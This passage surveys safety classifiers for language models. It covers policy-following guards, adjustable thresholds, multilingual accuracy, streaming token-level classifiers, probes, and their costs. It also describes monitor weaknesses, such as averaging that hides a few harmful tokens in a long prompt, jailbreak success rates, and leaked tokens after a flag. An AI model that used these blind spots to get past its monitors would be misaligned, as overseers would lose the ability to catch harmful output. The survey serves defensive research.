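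Mistral argues that there is no single correct set of categories, since a text that is useful to security researchers may harm people on a site for mental-health support. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that business goals matter, since a company funded by advertising may restrict content that antagonises advertisers, while a non-profit community may care more about content that makes its members feel unwelcome.

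With this design, the same guard could label the question about the lock differently under different policies. The policy for a locksmithing course could allow the question, and the policy for a children's homework app could forbid it.

#### How gpt-oss-safeguard performed

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test that gives the model several policies at once and counts an item as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every policy.

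| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI Moderation (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal tool) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before guard training | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |

Guard training added about 14 points on the internal test, enough for the larger model to outscore gpt-5-thinking. A score of 46% can reflect much higher accuracy on individual policies, because a model must get every policy right for an item to count. If each item came with five policies and a model was right on each 86% of the time, independently, it would get all five right only 47% of the time. The report doesn't give the actual number of policies.

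The gains on the public sets were much smaller. Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, which has a fixed policy, scores 81.3 on OpenAI Moderation and 82.8 on ToxicChat in loose mode. The two companies may have used different versions of ToxicChat, but these results give little sign that reading a policy improves accuracy on familiar kinds of harm. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for complex risks. It argues for using gpt-oss-safeguard mainly when policies change quickly or developers don't have that many examples.

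#### How Shieldstral learns to tell policies apart

Shieldstral also takes its policy from the developer, but it doesn't reason in words. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) describe an input with three parts: an instruction setting the context and strictness, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text or image to judge. The score comes from the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no", as in ShieldGemma, and the researchers counted any score above 0.5 as a violation in their tests.

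A guard like this could learn to answer "yes" to any unpleasant text, whatever the question. To prevent that, Calvi and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each violated one category but not a closely related one, and write a question about each category. The guard then trained on each text twice, once with the question whose correct answer was "yes" and once with the question whose correct answer was "no". This produced about 4.4 million examples, in addition to 45.2 million from public text datasets and 4.5 million with images.

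For the test, the researchers wrote a separate list of 52 narrow categories and used different language models to generate the items. Each question is paired with different texts. For example, the guard might have to answer "yes" to a question about physical violence when the text describes an assault, and "no" when it describes a kidnapping.

Before safety training, the underlying model never reported a violation. Training on public data alone gave an F1 of 61.1 on the validation set, because the guard found only 46.0% of the violations. Adding the generated pairs raised recall to 95.0% and F1 to 84.4. The finished model, which blends the weights of three versions, scored 91.3 on the test set. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 94.1, but it has nearly seven times as many parameters and writes out a chain of reasoning for every item.

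These scores show that a small guard can tell similar harms apart, but they may overstate how well it would follow a company's real policy. The test items come from the same kind of rewriting as the training pairs, and ten of the twelve broad areas of harm have a rough counterpart in training. Each policy is also a single short question, while a platform's rules can run to several pages of definitions and exceptions.

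Calvi and colleagues used a language model to check the public labels in their training data, and removed items where the model's label differed. This filtered out mistakes, but probably also borderline items that one dataset's policy treats differently from most others.

#### When a new rule contradicts what the guard has learned

*SingGuard* (Bai, He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder kind of change. The SingGuard model, from Ant Group, handles text and images and checks content against whatever rules the developer supplies. Its training data includes the same content under different sets of rules, relabelled for each set. The test has 2,000 items in four equal groups, depending on whether the supplied rules agree with the guard's default policy. The table gives accuracy for SingGuard in its reasoning mode and for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model.

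| Default verdict | Verdict under the supplied rules | SingGuard | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 91.6% | 94.4% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 75.8% | 52.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 72.2% | 73.8% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 57.0% | 38.0% |

SingGuard missed 43% of the items that a new rule had made unsafe. It was also no better than the general model at letting through content that the supplied rules no longer covered. These results are much weaker than Shieldstral's, but the models and tests differ. Shieldstral's test requires the guard to identify which harm a text contains, and any guard would classify nearly all the texts as harmful. In SingGuard's test, the guard has to flag content it has learned to classify as harmless, such as talk of cheating on a gaming forum.

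Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter guard, on policies that contradict one another, so that it could not succeed by memorising any one of them. They report that it matched or beat much larger general models in seven areas of harm. Their company, Zentropi, has since built its own benchmark for how well a model follows the rules it is given. According to Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), its latest guard scores 0.766 on this benchmark, up from 0.634 for the previous version.

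#### Writing the policy

The developer now has to write the rules, and the guard's accuracy depends on how clear they are. Bai and colleagues warn that vague, incomplete or conflicting rules can still produce inconsistent verdicts. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends organising a policy like a moderation team's manual rather than an essay. Large platforms already have such manuals, but a small company may not. Chakrabarti and colleagues explain that frontline moderators mostly aren't allowed to use discretion, so policy teams try to write rules that leave little room for it.

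A guard may not follow even a clear policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research in which small changes to a prompt's wording changed a language model's moderation decisions. OpenAI cautions that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can contain made-up content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model received. A developer who uses the reasoning to check a verdict should compare that reasoning with the actual policy.

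### A score with an adjustable threshold

A continuous score lets the developer choose from many levels of strictness instead of two. If a guard gave the question about the lock a score of 0.4, a general chatbot with a threshold of 0.5 would answer it, and a children's product with a threshold of 0.3 would block it. Mistral recommends Shieldstral's score both for setting a threshold and for ranking items by confidence, which would let human moderators start with the most likely violations.

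Several guards released in late 2026 return scores based on a policy written by the developer. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) call them "decision models" in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, meaning models that score predefined answers instead of writing a response. PolicyLM, which has 1.7 billion parameters, reads a policy and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories in one pass. Ponak and colleagues say it is fast enough for live chat.

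CoPE-B-S1 likewise answers many policy questions at once. Zentropi warns that when a model gets several questions in one prompt, its verdict on one policy can influence its verdict on another. The company trained CoPE-B-S1 to keep the answers independent, but still suggests repeating any question with a low-confidence answer in a separate prompt before taking a serious step.

The main difficulty with raising a guard's threshold to make it more tolerant is that the score measures the guard's confidence that content breaks a rule, not how serious the harm would be. In documentation for its moderation tool, Coop, the non-profit ROOST describes a score of 0 from Zentropi's models as confidently safe, 0.5 as uncertain and 1 as confidently violating. A mild insult that plainly breaks a rule can therefore score 0.95, while an ambiguous message that may be a death threat scores 0.5. Raising the threshold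 would let the possible threat through and still block the insult.

A single threshold also can't settle a disagreement about categories. If one company objects to gambling but not to swearing, and another has the opposite view, no threshold on a general "unsafe" score will suit them both. They need a separate score and threshold for each category, or different policies.

The developer sets the threshold, but the guard's training determines what each score means. Zentropi says that no calibration works everywhere because every platform has a different mix of content. A threshold of 0.5 may block 1% of safe messages on one site and 5% on another. To measure this rate, a developer needs a labelled sample of its own traffic. It should measure the rate again after rewriting the policy, since the new wording may change the scores.

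Adjustable thresholds also work better for some guards than others. According to its documentation, Mozilla.ai's wrapper for *gpt-oss-safeguard* leaves the score empty because the model gives only a verdict. Using the probabilities of the verdict tokens instead may help little, because Chegini and colleagues found that guards put nearly all the probability on one verdict once they had finished reasoning.

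### Languages and cultures with little training data

A setting that works in English can behave differently in other languages. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives scores for both modes on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts. The table shows the 8B model's F1 and each language's share of the guard's training data.

| Language | Share of training data | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
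| English | 21.9% | 92.1 | 74.8 |
| Spanish | 2.7% | 88.9 | 77.4 |
| Chinese | 26.6% | 90.6 | 62.4 |
| Japanese | 4.8% | 91.3 | 53.9 |
| Arabic | 4.7% | 88.4 | 43.5 |

The five languages score within four points of each other in strict mode, but Arabic falls 31 points behind English in loose mode. The guard evidently flags most of the Arabic prompts, but labels them controversial more often than unsafe. A developer who chose loose mode after testing in English would unintentionally give Arabic speakers a much more permissive filter. The amount of training data doesn't explain the pattern, since Spanish has a smaller share than Arabic and does better than English in loose mode.

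*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) compared guards with human judgement on 1,440 replies from three Arabic language models. Two experts labelled each reply, and a third settled disagreements. Qwen3Guard in strict mode matched the final label 84.7% of the time, Llama Guard 4 65.3% and PolyGuard 59.0%. Labelling every reply safe would have scored 57.6%, so PolyGuard did barely better than no guard. It found only 6.7% of the unsafe replies.

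PolyGuard's result is surprising because its F1 on Arabic responses was 77.2 in the Qwen report. PolyGuard's developers built that test by translating English data, as they did for the training set, so a good score may be weak evidence of how well it classifies replies that a model writes in Arabic. However, the sample probably favours Qwen3Guard. About half of the replies came from those that at least one guard had flagged, and Qwen3Guard flagged the most, so harmful replies that it missed were less likely to be included.

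The choice of guard and mode also changes conclusions about the chat models. On the full benchmark, Qwen3Guard in strict mode classified 19.8% of replies from Karnak 1, an Arabic model, as unsafe. The share was 9.1% in loose mode, 8.8% with Llama Guard 4 and 0.8% with PolyGuard. Karnak 1 ranked as the safest of the three chat models under PolyGuard but the least safe under the other two guards.

Abdelnasser and colleagues wrote their prompts in standard Arabic and five regional varieties, but 98.5% of the labelled replies were in standard Arabic. The comparison therefore barely tests how well guards judge replies in dialect.

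Some of the differences are about categories rather than language skills. The researchers used Qwen3Guard to sort one set of harmful prompts. Human reviewers found that the prompts it labeled "politically sensitive" consistently belonged under defamation in their industry taxonomy. The researchers also caution that material adapted to be sensitive for Arabic readers isn't harmful in every culture. Even with the same taxonomy and language, the two experts initially agreed on only 85.8% of the replies.

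Although a policy written by the developer can take account of local norms, the guard also has to work in the users' language. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but only as a chat model answering general-knowledge questions, which OpenAI says doesn't directly measure how well it classifies content under a policy. At the highest reasoning setting, the 120b model scored 85.3% in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. A developer with Yoruba-speaking users would still need to test the guard on Yoruba text.

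## Streaming classifiers that judge each token

Most chat products show a reply word by word as the main model produces it. A guard that needs the complete reply can therefore judge it only after the user has seen it, unless the product holds the text back and makes every user wait. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) treat word-by-word display as something a practical safeguard must preserve.

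Rerunning an ordinary guard on the unfinished text repeats work and applies the guard to a kind of text it never trained on. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on complete responses. The model wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless responses when it judged them complete, and about 37% when it ran after every token.

A streaming classifier is trained on unfinished text. It stores its intermediate results, so each new token takes one more step of computation rather than another pass through the whole conversation.

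### How Qwen3Guard-Stream works

Qwen3Guard-Stream is a separate model that runs alongside the main one, and it comes in the same three sizes as the generative variant. The product sends the user's prompt to both models at once. The guard labels the prompt, and the product either stops there or lets the main model answer. As the main model answers, the product forwards each token to the guard, which returns a label of safe, controversial or unsafe.

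A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the internal state. Qwen3Guard-Stream takes the state after the last layer, h, from which a chat model would compute its next word. It feeds h to two sets of classification heads, one for prompts and one for responses. For a response, the computation is

x = LayerNorm(W_pre h)

risk = softmax(W_risk x)

category = softmax(W_cat x).

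The three W terms are weights that the guard learns. LayerNorm rescales the numbers to a standard range, and softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. The prompt heads do the same with their own weights. (In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the equation for the response category repeats the prompt's weights. This is apparently a misprint, since the text describes two independent paths.)

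The guard labels each token using the state h, which depends on the prompt and the response so far. The word "mix" can therefore get a different label in a cake recipe than in instructions for a bomb. The state can't depend on later tokens.

Training uses cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the guard gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. A prompt is already complete when it arrives, so the guard computes its loss only once, at the marker that ends the user's turn. For a response of T tokens, it computes a loss at every token and takes the average:

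L_response = (1/T) × Σ (L_risk + L_category).

The total loss is the prompt loss plus the response loss. Safe text has no harm category, so the category loss applies only where the correct label is unsafe or controversial. If a 100-token response becomes unsafe at token 61, the risk head trains on all 100 tokens and the category head trains on only the last 40.

In the Qwen team's evaluation, the guard flags a response only when two consecutive tokens are each labeled unsafe or controversial. If the labels for six tokens are safe, unsafe, safe, safe, unsafe and unsafe, the guard ignores the isolated unsafe label at the second token and flags the response at the sixth. The whole response then takes the sixth token's category.

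### Finding where a response becomes unsafe

The response loss requires a correct label for every token, but safety datasets label whole answers. Copying an answer's label to all its tokens would teach the guard that harmless openings are unsafe, because many harmful replies begin with the same polite sentence as harmless ones. Labelling tokens by hand is slow, and people often disagree about which token makes a text unsafe. For its timing tests, the Qwen team asked annotators to mark the first unsafe sentence instead.

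To label the training data, the team looked for the onset, the first token at which a response becomes unsafe. It did this automatically for each response that already had an unsafe or controversial label:

1. Cut the response off after a given token.
2. Have several different language models continue the text. Each continuation is called a rollout.
3. Have Qwen3Guard-Gen judge each completed response, and check whether it labels at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial.
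4. Have a large general model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judge the unfinished text by itself, with instructions not to predict what comes next.
5. Repeat this for every token. The first token that fails both checks is the onset.

The onset token and all later tokens get the response's original label, and earlier tokens count as safe. The team chose the 85% threshold because the resulting labels agreed well with human labels in a pilot experiment.

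The second check is there because language models can drift into harmful text from a harmless beginning. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house, and the reply has four sentences. The first explains how door locks work. The second announces that there are three ways to open one without a key. The third gives usable instructions, and the fourth warns that burglary is a crime. With invented figures for 20 rollouts, the checks might come out like this:

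| Text so far | Rollouts flagged | At least 85%? | Verdict on the text alone | Label for the newest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 7 (35%) | No | Safe | Safe |
| Sentences 1–2 | 18 (90%) | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| Sentences 1–3 | 20 (100%) | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe (onset) |
| Sentences 1–4 | 20 (100%) | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The rollouts alone would place the onset in the second sentence, and the guard would learn to flag a phrase that any locksmith might use. The second check moves the onset to the third sentence. (The real procedure works token by token, so the onset would fall somewhere inside that sentence.)

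The warning in the fourth sentence is harmless, but it still gets the unsafe label because labels never switch back. This matters little for a guard whose purpose is to stop the reply. Since the labels stay unsafe, a well-trained guard should flag every token after the onset, so waiting for a second flag under the two-token rule delays the stop by only one token.

The labelling takes a lot of compute. The report doesn't give the number of rollouts per token, but with ten, a 300-token response would need 3,000 continuations, each with its own verdict. The streaming guard also inherits mistakes from Qwen3Guard-Gen, whose verdicts decide the first check.

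Li and colleagues found a much cheaper way to label words for their guard, the Streaming Content Monitor. A language model labels each sentence of a response as harmful or harmless, and each word then gets a label based on its sentence and its part of speech. In a harmful sentence, nouns, verbs and adjectives count as harmful, while words such as "the" and "into" count as harmless. All the words in a harmless sentence count as harmless. The researchers had first tried asking a strong model to pick out the harmful words, and comparing the probabilities that censored and uncensored versions of a model gave to each word. When they checked the results by hand, neither method gave reasonable labels.

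Li and colleagues built a dataset of 29,000 prompts and responses this way. Only about a third of the words in the harmful responses are labeled harmful, and these words are spread fairly evenly, so the guard can't learn to rely on position. The labels are crude. In a reply to a burglar, "lock" would be labeled harmful in "Slide the pick into the lock". The same word is labeled harmless in ordinary replies, which should train the guard to use the context. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not capture every nuance.

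During training, the monitor also has a second scorer, which judges the complete response from its last token. The loss combines the two:

L = α L_token + (1 − α) L_response + β L_logic

L_logic = −log(1 − r + r × m).

Here r is the score for the complete response, m is the highest score of any token, and α and β set the weight of each part. The logic term enforces the rule that a harmful response must contain at least one harmful token. When r is 0.9, the term is 1.27 if m is 0.2, but only 0.05 if m is 0.95. The term has almost no effect when a token scores high in a response that scores low, but the token labels already penalise that. After training, the developer removes the second scorer and runs only the token scorer.

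*PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba's AAIG group, trains on conversations divided into labelled segments, a compromise between labelling each token and labelling whole responses. The loss applies only at selected positions near the end of each segment, where the guard has processed enough of the text to classify it. This means nobody has to identify the exact word where the harm begins.

### Learning from labels for whole responses

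Anthropic's 2025 output classifier needs no token labels. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with a value head, a classification head with one output. At each token, it estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful. It is designed to stop the reply when this estimate passes a threshold, though Li and colleagues group it with guards that need the complete response. The training data is synthetic and based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which for the main system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

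For a response with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the loss is

L = λ L_next-token + Σ BCE(y, p_t).

BCE is cross-entropy for two classes, and the sum runs over every token. The first term keeps training the model to predict the next word, which helps prevent it from fitting the safety data too closely. The number p_t changes during training:

p_t = (1 − ω) × (score at token t) + ω × (highest score so far).

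The weight ω starts at 0 and rises to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training. The highest score so far matters because a product can't reverse a decision to stop. If a harmless response gets scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, the highest scores so far are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8, so the false alarm at the second token also adds to the loss at the third. Sharma and colleagues phased in the loss based on the highest score because it gives a training signal only to the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable.

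This approach still labels the harmless opening of a harmful response "harmful". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two responses that begin with the same harmless sentence, only one of which goes on to become harmful. An ordinary loss pushes the score for the shared sentence towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful.

They solved this for a probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal state of the main model. Their probe joins the states from all layers into one long list of numbers, ψ, and computes a raw score at each token:

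z_t = w · ψ_t + b.

A function called the sigmoid turns z_t into a probability. A negative score means "probably harmless" and a positive score "probably harmful". The probe first averages the raw scores over the last 16 tokens. Training then gives each position a weight that depends on its averaged score, z̄_t:

weight_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄ / τ).

The constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1. At that setting, a response with averaged scores of −3, −1 and 2 at three positions has weights of 0.006, 0.047 and 0.946.

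| True label of the response | Loss with equal weights | Loss with these weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| Harmless | 0.83 | 2.03 |

If the response is harmful, the low scores at the beginning add almost nothing to the loss, so the probe can correctly score a harmless opening as harmless. If the response is harmless, the high score at the end adds more than twice as much to the loss as it would with equal weights. That suits a streaming guard, because one false alarm blocks everything that follows. Weighting by the size of the score, regardless of its sign, would bring the original problem back, since it would penalise the probe for confidently scoring tokens as harmless before the harm begins.

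Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, also start from whole-response labels, but use them to select existing signals instead of training a classifier. They rely on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at any token, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. For each feature j, the method finds the highest activation in each response and compares unsafe with safe responses:

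s_j = (mean_unsafe − mean_safe) / (SD_unsafe + SD_safe).

A feature that averages 4 in unsafe responses and 1 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, gets a score of 2. The method typically keeps the 32 features with the highest scores. At each token the model generates, the method multiplies each feature's activation by its score, s_j, adds up the results, and stops the reply if the total exceeds a threshold.

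Fang and colleagues call this "training-free". The selection step involves no training, but someone has to train the autoencoder and label the responses. They propose reusing public autoencoders, but describe training one on Qwen3Guard-Gen for their main experiments. In that setup, the features come from a guard model that runs beside the main model. The method also worked on Qwen3-8B, a general model, so a developer could run it inside the main model.

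NExT-Guard argues that guards trained on token labels learn to react to keywords. In its tests, Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to stop replies before the point that human annotators had marked. A similar objection may apply to NExT-Guard's own method. It selects features by their single highest activation, on the reasoning that specific words or short phrases often trigger a risk, and it can stop a reply based on one token's score.

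### Turning many scores into one decision

A streaming guard judges every token, so a longer response gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a guard wrongly flags one harmless token in a thousand, and its errors are independent. It would then flag at least one token in 39% of harmless 500-token responses. Requiring two flags in a row, as Qwen's rule does, would cut that share to about 0.05%. Neighbouring tokens share nearly the same context, so real errors cluster, and the two-flag rule will reduce false alarms by less than this calculation suggests.

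The Streaming Content Monitor stops a reply once it has flagged k tokens as harmful, consecutive or not. Li and colleagues chose k from 1 to 10 on a validation set, and found that raising it reduced false alarms but let more harmful responses through. They suggest a small k for children's products and a larger one for customer service, where false alarms annoy users. Since the count never resets, a few scattered errors in a long harmless reply can add up to k. Qwen's rule doesn't have this problem, but it could miss a response in which flagged and unflagged tokens alternate.

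Cunningham and colleagues smooth the scores instead. In use, their probe replaces the 16-token average with a running average:

average_t = α z_t + (1 − α) × average_(t−1).

This average gives more weight to recent tokens and requires the software to store only one number between tokens. An isolated spike barely moves the average, while a harmful passage raises it steadily. The disadvantage is that the average takes a few tokens to respond.

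Averaging token scores over an entire text can fail when the text is long. Suppose a 10,000-token prompt contains ten harmful tokens that each score 5, and every other token scores −1. The average is about −0.99, so the prompt looks harmless. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using probes trained to find requests for help with cyberattacks. They wanted to train on short prompts because training on long ones cost more than ten times as much.

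They began with attention probes, which compute a weighted average and learn which tokens deserve more weight. These probes raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Their MultiMax probe has several scoring vectors, called heads, and adds up each head's highest score:

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j).

Here y_j is the internal state at token j after a small network has processed it, and v_h is the scoring vector of head h. The ten harmful tokens now count as much in a long prompt as in a short one. Another version takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result, which makes it less sensitive to a single odd token. Kramár and colleagues tested only prompts and left probes for the model's responses to future work. Their results support these ways of combining scores but don't show how well the probes would work on a reply in progress.

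*PGuard* takes input from several layers of the main model, and a small learned gate sets each layer's weight at each token. The simplest version classifies the result immediately. A second version adds a memory by keeping running averages at several speeds, so it can compare the current token with both the last few words and the longer history. A third uses a gated recurrent unit, a small network that learns how much of its memory to keep and how much to replace at each token. The versions with running averages gave steadier verdicts. About 93% of the responses they flagged had a run of at least 50 high-scoring tokens, compared with 60–69% for the simplest version.

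*PGuard* can also report a score only about every ten tokens, since harm usually develops over a phrase. Its memory still updates at every token, so no text is skipped.

The product then has to act quickly on the classifier's decision. During Anthropic's tests, an error in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged harmful content. The Qwen team tried a framework called CARE, which holds back the newest 40 tokens. When Qwen3Guard-Stream flags something, CARE returns to an earlier point in the response and has the main model try again, up to five times.

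### A separate model or a probe

A separate streaming model needs only the text of the conversation, so a company that builds its product on another developer's model can run one without access to that model's weights. Li and colleagues point out that the company can also update its guard without retraining the main model, and can respond to a flag by refusing, generating a new reply or switching to another model.

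A probe reads the main model's internal state at every token, so only whoever runs the model can use one. A probe is also specific to that model. *PGuard* trained its layer gate and classifiers separately for each main model, and the selected layers differed between models. A developer that replaces its main model has to retrain the probe and set new thresholds.

In exchange, a probe needs very little extra computation. It reads internal states that the main model computes anyway, while a separate guard needs its own memory and does its own computation for each token. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. The actual saving depends on the serving software, because copying scores off the graphics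 processor at the wrong point can delay the main model by much more than the probe's own arithmetic does.

The two designs also miss different things. A separate guard has to interpret the text on its own, and a small one may misinterpret what a much larger main model wrote. It may also lack context. Anthropic's 2025 output classifier received only the response, not the prompt, so it could miss harm that was apparent only from the two together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a classifier that takes both.

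A probe reads the main model's internal representation of the conversation, but it can use only what a simple calculation can extract. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probes trained on short prompts did not generalize well to long ones. Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their separate classifiers did. Neither probes nor separate streaming classifiers can take later text into account when judging a token, and the Qwen team lists ambiguous phrases early in a response as a weakness of its streaming variant.

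Because their errors differ, the two designs work well together. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. In their final system, the probe reads every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The final score is a weighted sum of the raw scores:

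z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

The probe never blocks a reply by itself, so its threshold can be low. Kramár and colleagues instead use two thresholds. The probe's classification is final when its score is very low or very high, and a language model classifies the cases in between. This saves more computation, but if the probe gives harmless text a very high score, the user can be blocked without a second check. In both systems, harmful text that gets a low score from the probe never reaches the second classifier.

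## Accuracy, delay and cost of the two designs

The Qwen team ran its generative and streaming variants on the same tests, and the results are the most direct evidence of how much accuracy a developer gives up for speed.

### Accuracy on the same tests

The table gives the streaming variant's average F1 from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. The number in brackets is the difference from the generative variant of the same size.

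| Size | English prompts | English responses | Chinese prompts | Chinese responses | Multilingual prompts | Multilingual responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 88.3 (−1.7) | 81.1 (−2.8) | 84.4 (−0.7) | 85.0 (−2.1) | 82.7 (−2.3) | 75.8 (−1.8) |
| 4B | 89.1 (−0.2) | 81.8 (−1.9) | 84.1 (−0.5) | 84.9 (−2.4) | 80.2 (−1.4) | 75.5 (−2.6) |
| 0.6B | 86.3 (−1.8) | 79.2 (−2.8) | 80.5 (−0.3) | 81.9 (−3.0) | 64.4 (−10.4) | 70.6 (−3.6) |

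On English responses, the 8B streaming variant averages 81.1 and the generative one 83.9. These averages use the better of strict and loose mode on each test. When every test uses the same mode, the generative variant still leads, by 2.7 points in strict mode and 1.7 in loose mode.

The Qwen team blames the gap on the classification head and on partial context. Partial context can't explain the losses on prompts, because the streaming variant labels a prompt only after its last token, so the 0.6B model's ten-point loss on multilingual prompts must have another cause. In strict mode the small streaming model beats the generative one in English, by 91.1 to 90.2, but across 30 less common languages it averages 61.5 against 72.2. At 4B the two averages for those languages are almost equal. Perhaps a small model that writes its verdict makes better use of what it learned about these languages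 in pretraining, but this is a guess, because the two variants' training differed in other ways too. Whatever the reason, a developer with users in many languages should probably avoid the smallest streaming model.

Partial context probably does lower accuracy on responses. In strict mode, the 8B model loses the most on SafeRLHF (from 70.5 to 64.6) and XSTest (from 92.1 to 87.5). XSTest replies mention alarming topics in harmless ways, and it may become clear only later in the reply that they are harmless. Length alone doesn't seem to be a problem, since on reasoning traces the 8B streaming variant loses only 0.4 points and the 4B one beats its generative counterpart by 1.4.

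Fang and colleagues ran both 8B variants on three sets of responses and found a similar gap, with the generative variant at 77.7 and the streaming variant at 75.7. Their own streaming method, NExT-Guard, scored 84.3, higher than any guard they tested on complete text. That lead comes from one dataset, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and the generative variant 63.2. On the other two, the generative variant was about three points ahead. NExT-Guard also led on prompts, by 90.8 to 84.4, but Fang and colleagues' scores for Qwen3Guard-Gen are close to those of its loose mode. In the Qwen team's tests, its strict mode averages 92.3 on the same three prompt sets.

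F1 also doesn't show how many chances each guard has to raise an alarm. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared the 0.6B variants as protection for GPT-4o, using four sets of harmless requests that look dangerous and four kinds of jailbreak. The streaming variant was stricter in this test. With the generative variant, which judged the prompt and the finished reply once, 17.1% of the harmless requests were refused and 30.3% of the jailbreaks succeeded. With the streaming variant, 28.4% of the harmless requests were refused and 17.2% of the jailbreaks succeeded.

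Running the generative guard repeatedly reverses that result. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both 8B variants on partial responses, adding one sentence at a time. Averaged over five test sets, the generative variant caught 77.9% of unsafe responses within two sentences, and the streaming variant caught 69.6%. But the generative variant also flagged 18.5% of safe responses at some point, compared with 9.3% for the streaming variant. On StreamSafe, a test from the same paper that includes reasoning, those rates were 45.4% and 12.6%. The generative variant learned from labels for complete texts, and an unfinished argument can look much worse than a finished one.

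### What repeated checking costs

Take a response of 1,024 tokens and a generative guard that checks it every 32 tokens. The guard reads 32 tokens at the first check, 64 at the second and all 1,024 at the last. The total is

32 × (1 + 2 + … + 32) = 32 × 528 = 16,896 tokens.

A streaming guard reads each token once, so it reads 1,024 tokens, while the generative guard reads 16.5 times as many. The gap widens with longer responses, because doubling the length roughly quadruples the generative guard's total. When the Qwen team timed both variants this way, the streaming variant's time rose nearly in proportion to response length, and the generative variant's rose much faster.

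This arithmetic applies only if the guard starts from the beginning at every check. Serving software can avoid this with prompt caching, which stores the guard's earlier calculations and reuses them as long as the beginning of the text stays the same. With caching, the generative guard also processes each token of the response only once.

Some repeated work remains because Qwen3Guard-Gen's template puts the instructions for the answer format after the conversation. When the response grows, the text before these instructions changes, so the guard has to process them again and write a new verdict. If the instructions take about 100 tokens and the verdict 15, then 32 checks add 3,680 tokens, for a total of 4,704. That is 4.6 times the streaming guard's total instead of 16.5 times. Writing the 15 verdict tokens also takes longer than reading 15 tokens, since a model can read many tokens at once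 but writes one at a time. Reading the probabilities of the label tokens, as ShieldGemma does, would avoid most of the writing.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used both designs in their 2025 system. They trained the input classifier to predict a verdict as the next token. They gave the output classifier a value head so that the product could keep streaming responses and the software could reuse stored calculations at each token. Together, the two classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model.

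A year later, Cunningham and colleagues found that their standard input classifier also worked well on responses, without special training. Their "exchange classifier" first assesses the prompt, then checks the response in batches of tokens as the main model produces it, with prompt caching to limit the cost. It cost about 50% more than the earlier pair, mainly because a larger model now checked the outputs. Hired testers found serious gaps at less than half the earlier rate (2 in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000), though with only two cases the ratio is uncertain. The system shows that guards built to judge complete text can monitor a response during generation, which the Qwen team had called "almost impossible".

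Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the cost by checking all traffic with a smaller model, which passes roughly 10% of it to the larger classifier. The smaller model has about a third of the larger one's size and cost, but it accounts for about 77% of the total cost because it runs on everything. Together, the two models were 5.4 times cheaper than the single exchange classifier. Newer models and faster software explain much of this saving, since the updated larger classifier alone was already three times cheaper. Replacing the small model with a probe made the system more than 40 times cheaper than the single exchange classifier. That version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, while the 2025 system had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

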